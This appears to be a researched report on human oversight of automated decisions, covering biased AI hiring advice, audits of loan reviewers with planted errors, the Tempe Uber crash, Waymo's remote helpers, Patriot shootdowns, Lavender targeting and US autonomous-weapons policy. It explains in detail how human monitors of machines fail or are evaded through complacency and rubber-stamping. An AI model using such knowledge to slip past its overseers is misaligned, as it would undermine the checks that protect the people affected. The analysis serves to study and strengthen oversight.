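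Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some had no AI, some saw the fair model's grades and some saw the generic model's. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference, because participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which strongly favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

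Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Like the radiologists in Agarwal's study, they gave the advice too little weight, but its bias still carried over into their decisions. Reviewers can therefore pass on a model's discrimination even if they often override it.

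Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is less informative than it sounds, because someone who prefers men will agree more often with a model that favors men even if they ignore it. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with no AI, which suggests that the tools did not make people's biases worse.

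The experiment has other limits. Adding numbers differs from doing a real job, the sums of money were small, and nobody had to face a colleague, a regulator or a rejected applicant. Leaving out gender also doesn't guarantee fairness, since income can partly stand in for gender. Still, the participants were professionals making choices in their own field with an explicit warning, and many real reviewers get less help.

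In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The generic models were somewhat more accurate than the fair ones on the researchers' data, so an employer that cares only about performance might well prefer them. Reviewers who put the employer first are unlikely to resist that choice. The researchers recommend that organisations also monitor overrides for bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases.

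### How an auditor could test the review

An auditor first needs to know what the reviewer is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A bank employee who reviews loan refusals is mainly there to detect errors, so the audit should measure how many errors the employee catches and how many correct outputs the employee changes to wrong ones.

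Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. Suppose an employee reviews 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and reading the documents in a file takes at least five. Most of the files can't have had a full reading. But the employee may have set sensible priorities, spending 30 seconds on each of 220 clear cases and more than 18 minutes on each of the other 20. An auditor should therefore check the spread of times, which files got the long reviews, and whether the employee opened the documents at all.

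A long review doesn't prove that the reviewer thought carefully, or even that the reviewer did the work. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

Override quality is a better measure, but it can mislead. Suppose the machine predicts that 15% of a group of refused applicants would default. Reviewers overturn 200 of these refusals, and only 12 of the borrowers (6%) default. The reviewers may have picked out the good risks, or the machine may have overestimated the risk for the whole group. To find out, the bank could lend to a small random sample of similar applicants whom no reviewer had selected. If 15% of them default, the reviewers' judgement was valuable, and if 6% do, it added nothing. Without such a sample, the bank has the same selective labels problem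 as the courts, because it can't observe whether applicants whose refusals were upheld would have repaid.

Planted errors avoid the problem because the auditor already knows the right answer. Airport security uses this method by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A bank could mix old or invented applications into the daily queue, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one, and remove them before sending any letters.

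Suppose a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors and wrongly reverses 6 of 200 correct recommendations. The estimated catch rate is 40% and the rate of wrong reversals is 3%, the same as for the reviewer in the opening section. A reviewer with these rates reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 7% of the time. With 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. At two planted errors a day, the test takes 25 working days. It takes less time to identify a reviewer who simply approves the machine's recommendations. If a reviewer catches none of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate is very unlikely to be above 10%.

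Results like these would weaken the claim in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred or that a scheme is prone to it. Planted errors can show that a bank's reviewers regularly accept recommendations that the file contradicts, though they can't prove what a reviewer was thinking in one applicant's case.

The errors a bank plants to test its reviewers have to resemble the machine's real ones. Reviewers will catch an income with an extra zero more easily than a plausible score based on someone else's debts, so a test full of obvious mistakes will overstate how well they do. Planting many errors also makes errors more common, which probably keeps reviewers more alert. The bank can use this effect by planting errors permanently, so that reviewers always work under the test conditions.

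Discrimination needs a different test, because a single decision rarely reveals it. The auditor can send different reviewers copies of a file that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality, attach the same recommendation to each, and compare how often the reviewers override it for each version. The bank has to write down its standard of fairness before the test, or it will be able to explain away any result.

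None of the four laws sets a minimum share of machine errors that reviewers must catch, or requires testing reviewers with planted errors. FEDIL attributes the delay to the AI Act partly to unfinished technical standards and guidelines, so there is time to add such tests. A pass mark would have to depend on the machine's error rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a single number for every bank would make little sense. Regulators could instead require each bank to publish its reviewers' results next to the machine's, and to stop calling its decisions human if the reviewers change almost nothing.

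## Driverless cars and the people who supervise them

A person supervising a driverless car may have only a few seconds to prevent a crash, because a car travelling at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second. Companies use people in two main ways. Some put a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the software fails. This person is "on the loop" because the car keeps driving if they do nothing. Other companies leave the seat empty, and the car sends a question to remote staff when its software can't determine what to do.

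### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with experimental driving software and employed an operator to sit at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

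| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
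| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle directly ahead, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to recognise that she was crossing. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

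The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they gave the software a second to check the hazard and the operator a second to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and both systems might send commands to the brakes. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

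The design therefore relied on the operator in the situations where she had the least time to react. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

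### How Uber set up the job

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

Uber's rules required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and banned phones. A camera filmed each operator, but managers seldom looked at the footage unless someone had reported a problem. In the about ten months before the Tempe crash, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for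 her performance.

### Why attention declines when failures are rare

Bainbridge argued that even an operator who is trying hard can't watch an uneventful display for long. Operators also get little feedback when they look away. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours, and an operator looks away 34% of the time, regardless of the traffic. She will go nearly 300 hours on average, or more than seven working weeks, before a mistake happens while she is looking away. If engineers make the software ten times safer, she will go nearly 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Throughout that time, her experience suggests that looking away does no harm.

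The NTSB calls this loss of vigilance "automation complacency". A complacent operator has stopped collecting the evidence that would show that the machine is wrong, unlike a radiologist with automation bias, who has at least seen the scan.

An employer who hires hundreds of people to watch a mostly reliable machine should expect some of them to stop watching. Streaming a television show on the job was still wrong, and plenty of operators presumably kept their eyes on the road. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Immediate warnings give operators feedback that the road doesn't, although a camera can only check where they are looking.

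### How far a car travels during a takeover

Before a car can stop, the person has to see the danger, understand it and reach the brake. If this takes t seconds, the car's total stopping distance is

vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. The Tempe car was travelling at almost exactly 20 metres per second for most of the approach, and police estimated that it could have braked at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. The response times below are illustrative.

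| Response time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 30 m | 52 m |
| 3 seconds | 60 m | 82 m |
| 4 seconds | 80 m | 102 m |
| 5 seconds | 100 m | 122 m |

Herzberg was about 107 metres away when the software first detected her, and the operator would have had a clear view of her. An operator already watching the road could have stopped in about half that distance, but one who needed five seconds to look up and understand the scene could not have stopped in time.

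The operator looked up with less than 20 metres left, when even instant full braking would not quite have stopped the car in time. The alarm sounded with less than 4 metres left. An earlier alarm would have helped only if she had responded quickly. Volvo's system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. If she had taken 1.5 seconds to respond, she would have cut the speed at impact to roughly 14 mph, but if she had taken 2.5 seconds, she would not have slowed the car at all.

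A company can't rely on a person to take over driving at the last moment unless that person is already attentive, but most drivers value automation because it lets them be less attentive.

### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

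Only the operator received a criminal punishment. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

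The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. The operator had enough control to prevent the death, and she broke a clear rule. But she had no say in the disabled brakes, the one-second delay or the removal of her colleague, and she could not have known from the driver's seat that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg. It was reasonable to hold her responsible, but not to treat her as the only one responsible, because the next operator would have been given the same job.

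In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame in a similar case, a civil suit over a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a phone he had dropped, and his car ran through a junction, killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The jury found him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. One verdict doesn't settle the law, but it shows that a warning to pay attention may not protect a manufacturer when drivers predictably stop doing so.

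### Cars that send questions

Robotaxi companies avoid the takeover problem by not assigning anyone to take over. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck must remain safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway, even if nobody responds to its request.

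Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, gave the fullest account. According to its reply, published with Aurora's, remote staff don't watch the cars. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of staff, and one of them answers, usually within seconds. Staff may check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while it waits, usually resolves the question before an answer arrives, and can reject the advice. Staff can't steer or brake the car, and the company doesn't expect them to prevent collisions. The closest they come to remote driving is using a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training.

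Tesla's staff have more direct power. They can temporarily drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph if everything else has failed.

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. About half are in the Philippines, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only one of the companies to use overseas staff. A more specialised American team handles collisions and dealings with the police. The median connection delay each way is 150 milliseconds from the United States and 250 from abroad, which hardly matters for answering a question, though it would for steering.

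A Waymo helper is in the loop when a car waits for an answer before it moves. If the car carries on while the question is pending, the helper may have no influence. Waymo and the other companies treat the software's ability to reject bad advice as a central safeguard. Senator Markey's office says that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this safeguard. If a car can act on a wrong answer, helpers can do harm as well as good, like a reviewer who reverses correct results.

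### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for confirmation first. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, according to Waymo, and cars stood in the road while they waited for confirmation.

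*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing to the state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. The city does not know the median or longest wait because Waymo claims the details are confidential.

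A stationary car can put people in danger even though it rarely hits anyone. One stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Axios reported that Waymo told the regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The city's records, which list three cases involving the fire department, support that, though its staff were too busy to record everything. The city also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

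Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He seems right that management should have acted, since Waymo's managers could have withdrawn the cars sooner. They suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., more than three hours after the fire began, and the city received most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. But the software also contributed, because its caution at dark signals generated the requests.

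### Why average staffing fails when requests come together

A small queueing example shows how this can happen. Waymo doesn't disclose its request rates, so the numbers are invented, except that the ratio of helpers to cars is close to Waymo's. Suppose 5 helpers support 200 cars and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Together the helpers can answer 10 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every 40 minutes on average. That makes 5 requests a minute across the fleet, which keeps the helpers busy half the time. If the requests are independent, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of under 2 seconds. More than 10 requests arrive in fewer than 2% of minutes, and the helpers soon catch up afterward.

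Now the power fails, and every car needs an answer after each 5 minutes of driving. If the helpers could respond at once, they would receive about 36 requests a minute. They can still answer only 10. With 200 cars sharing 10 answers a minute, each car gets one answer every 20 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving and the other 15 waiting or being served. In general, once the helpers are fully busy,

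time stopped per request = (number of cars ÷ answers per minute) − driving time between requests

So about 150 of the 200 cars are stopped at any moment. The company would need at least 19 helpers to keep up, nearly four times its usual number.

Demand on ordinary days doesn't show how many helpers a power cut would require, because cars usually request help independently and their requests average out. They average out even better in a larger fleet, so a company that plans from past demand can meet ordinary demand with fewer helpers per car as it grows. But a power cut gives all the cars in an area the same problem at the same time, so their requests arrive together and extra cars lengthen the queue. Sharing helpers between cities offers some protection, since power rarely fails everywhere at once, but the 829 cars in San Francisco were more than a quarter of Waymo's fleet.

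Real conditions could be better or worse than in the example. Waymo's cars resolve many of their own questions, which shortens the queue, but stalled cars can trap each other. Staff may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately, according to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the same surge also slowed its hotline's answers to emergency crews.

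Hiring for the worst day is expensive, so it may be better to prevent the requests. In the example, if a software update let cars drive for 20 minutes between requests, the original five helpers could just about keep up, though with some queues. Waymo has done something similar. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had updated its cars to handle dark junctions better and improved its staffing for emergencies, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). It wouldn't say how many staff it had added. City supervisor Myrna Melgar described the company's support as "adequate for the day-to-day".

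A 2024 California law also requires companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. This rule is useful because it sets a standard for the response itself and applies even on days when usual staffing is not enough. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators also need to set rules for remote assistance.

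### Which people still affect safety

An operator at the wheel can do more to prevent a crash than a remote helper can. In Tempe, the operator could have saved Herzberg's life, whereas none of Waymo's remote helpers would have been watching. But she had to stay alert through hundreds of uneventful hours to do so, and the job was badly designed for that. A remote helper's influence is narrower but probably more dependable, because the helper gets a specific question when an answer may be useful and doesn't have to watch long stretches of empty road.

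Remote help is also limited to problems that the software recognises. A remote helper would not have made the Tempe car safer, because its software predicted no collision until 1.5 seconds before impact and then planned to steer around Herzberg. Software that can misjudge a pedestrian with high confidence still needs an attentive person in the car, and preferably two, as well as working emergency brakes. Companies can reasonably remove that person only when the car is safe without them.

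Once they do, most human influence on safety moves to people over the loop. Engineers decide what makes a car send a request, planners decide how many helpers to employ, and managers decide when to take the fleet off the road. In San Francisco, these decisions mattered far more than the quality of any helper's advice.

The crash data suggest that Waymo's arrangement works well in ordinary conditions. By the company's own calculation, its cars drove 127 million miles with 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and the regulator publishes the reports, so outsiders can check the number of crashes more easily than they can check which human drivers Waymo chose for comparison.

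Insurance claims provide a partly independent check. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two in the distance Waymo has covered.

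These results make it likely that the cars crash less often than human drivers do, but they cover the cars and the remote staff together. They also leave out harms other than crashes, such as a delayed ambulance. To estimate what the remote staff add, outsiders would need to know how often their advice changes what a car does, and what happens when that advice is wrong or late. Markey asked for much of this information, and Waymo withheld it as confidential business information.

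## Military targeting and the time left for human judgement

When the operator in Tempe looked up, she had too little time to prevent a death. Soldiers who supervise weapons have the same problem when a missile is coming towards them. In other cases there is no external deadline, and an army decides how many seconds its officers spend on each target.

### From sensor to strike

American forces divide an attack on a newly discovered target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Drones, radars or phone intercepts pick up something of interest. Analysts or software work out what it is and where, and follow it if it moves. Someone chooses a weapon and weighs the likely harm to bystanders. After the strike, analysts check what it hit.

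People can decide at several points in this sequence. Before it starts, commanders over the loop set the rules of engagement, which fix what their forces may attack, where, and at what risk to civilians. An officer who must confirm a target or approve a strike is in the loop. If the weapon fires by itself, an operator on the loop may have a few seconds to stop it. An army can keep a person at any one of these points and automate the others.

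### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. Depending on its mode, it either recommends firing or fires unless the crew stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

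The crew were free to hold fire, but they had little basis for doing so. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the software. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. Like some of the operators in Douer and Meyer's analysis, they had no other information to check the machine's output against.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The operators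 could still have vetoed the launch, but they didn't realise they needed to.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never mounted. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main month of fighting, roughly 4,600 for each of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would produce about ten false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong more often than right. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

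### Lavender and the 20-second check

Officers using Lavender, an Israeli military system, in Gaza did not have to decide before an incoming missile struck. The main account is an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved wide use of these lists after officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct.

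One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and was no more than "a stamp of approval". The sources said they mostly checked that the target was a man. This could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or used a militant's old phone.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition.

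Both accounts include a database that analysts consulted and a human check before a strike, but they differ on what the database's output meant and how thorough the check was. The Guardian later found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find new Hamas members. His description is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, although he also said that people made the decisions. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony and may not apply to every unit or every month of the war. The army could clear up much of this by releasing records of how long officers spent on each file.

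The total reviewer time needed is the number of targets multiplied by the time spent on each. As an illustration, a fuller check might take twenty minutes.

| Targets | At 20 seconds each | At 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 minutes | 33 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 333 hours |
| 37,000 | 206 hours | 12,333 hours |

Twenty officers, each working ten hours a day, could review 37,000 names in about one day at 20 seconds each, or about two months at 20 minutes each. Not everyone Lavender marked became a target, so the real workload would have been smaller. Trained analysts may have been scarce, and militants move while their files await review, but twenty reviewers is a small staff for an army at war. If the reported 20 seconds is accurate, the army therefore largely chose to review names that quickly.

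The reported 90% accuracy also makes a brief check hard to defend. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants, or one for every nine militants. A reviewer who thinks killing a person marked by mistake is more than nine times as bad as leaving one militant alive for now should not approve a strike based on the list alone, even before counting bystanders. The reviewer would need further evidence, which is difficult to find in 20 seconds.

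The rules on acceptable civilian deaths may have mattered more than how well officers reviewed each target. Abraham's sources said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The army said that it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had authorised officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, which supports part of the sources' account. Under such a rule, an officer could check every name without error and still approve strikes that killed many civilians.

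### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Its current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This wording allows strikes that no human has individually approved, though many people read it as a promise that a human will approve every one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The judgement can also come well before the strike, in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous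 drone to attack tanks in a certain valley for one hour has exercised judgement in this sense, even if nobody sees the tanks before the drone fires.

The directive covers but does not ban weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.

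The directive addresses some of Patriot's problems. It requires an interface that shows trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The officer who readied the launchers needed this information. However, the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks and target objects, not people. This exemption seems to cover systems like Patriot. It is understandable, since such weapons have little time to act and a narrow purpose, but Patriot's operators were supervising it when it shot down friendly aircraft.

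Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 version. The flexibility has a legitimate use, because shooting down a missile calls for a different amount of human involvement than attacking a house. But the directive sets no minimum for either, so an outsider can't easily show that a commander has violated it.

### What changed in 2026

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new version moves towards more autonomy, but the directive's key phrase apparently stayed the same. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them, whereas people start them now. This would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare "may require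 the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be consistent with the new chapter, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rushed update might cut testing or limit commanders' and operators' judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September. There is no clear sign of a published update, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon must notify the congressional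 defence committees of any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

Congress may write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, which would make it harder to remove but leave it just as flexible. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee included the phrase in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which negotiators were still working on in November.

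Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach initial operations by October 2027.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over who may set limits on autonomous weapons went to court in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was a Pentagon supplier. According to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the company wanted its contract to rule out the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted that it allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

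Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough for them. The Pentagon worried about depending on a model that might refuse a task. It told the court that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

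The Pentagon has said that its AI does not select targets autonomously, so the two sides may have differed little about how it would use Claude at first. But American policy allows fully autonomous weapons, so a contract for all lawful uses would have allowed them too. Anthropic wanted a limit that would still apply if military practice changed. The Pentagon reasonably objected to letting a private company decide which lawful operations the military could carry out, especially since voters can't remove the company's managers. That objection doesn't answer Amodei's point about reliability, which is a matter for testing.

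In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued over both designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, but on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe, the majority read the second law as not requiring hostile intent, so it was enough that Claude might prove unreliable in operations. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent. Neither court had to decide whether current AI is fit to choose targets.

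The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the California ruling remained in place. Other suppliers now have a strong reason not to ask for similar limits. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use of their technology.

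### The UN talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

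About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. But a campaigner quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

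The mandate improves on open-ended discussion because it requires the experts to draft something. But the same consensus rule will apply when they finish, and the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest. These rules would not require a person to approve every shot at an incoming missile. Lavender would probably fall outside the ban even on Abraham's account, because an officer approved each target, although in only 20 seconds.

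### Does speed force people out?

Hegseth, quoted in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." The argument for removing people from individual decisions starts from how little time they have. Suppose a radar detects missiles 40 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre a second, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach them. The crew have 25 seconds to fire. An operator who needs 10 seconds to assess each missile can handle two, so 20 missiles arriving together would require ten operators, all working without a mistake. A side that insists on human approval for each shot will lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to automate, even if both would prefer to keep people in the loop. Jamming creates a similar reason to automate drones, because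 an operator who has lost contact can't approve an attack.

This argument is convincing for missile defence, but it doesn't extend to every kind of attack. A building stays where it is, and an army may have watched a suspected militant for weeks before it attacks his home. Some of these targets will escape during a longer review, which is a real loss, but a different one from being hit by a missile. Faster analysis could even give people more time for each decision, if the army used the hours saved to check targets and not just to find more of them.

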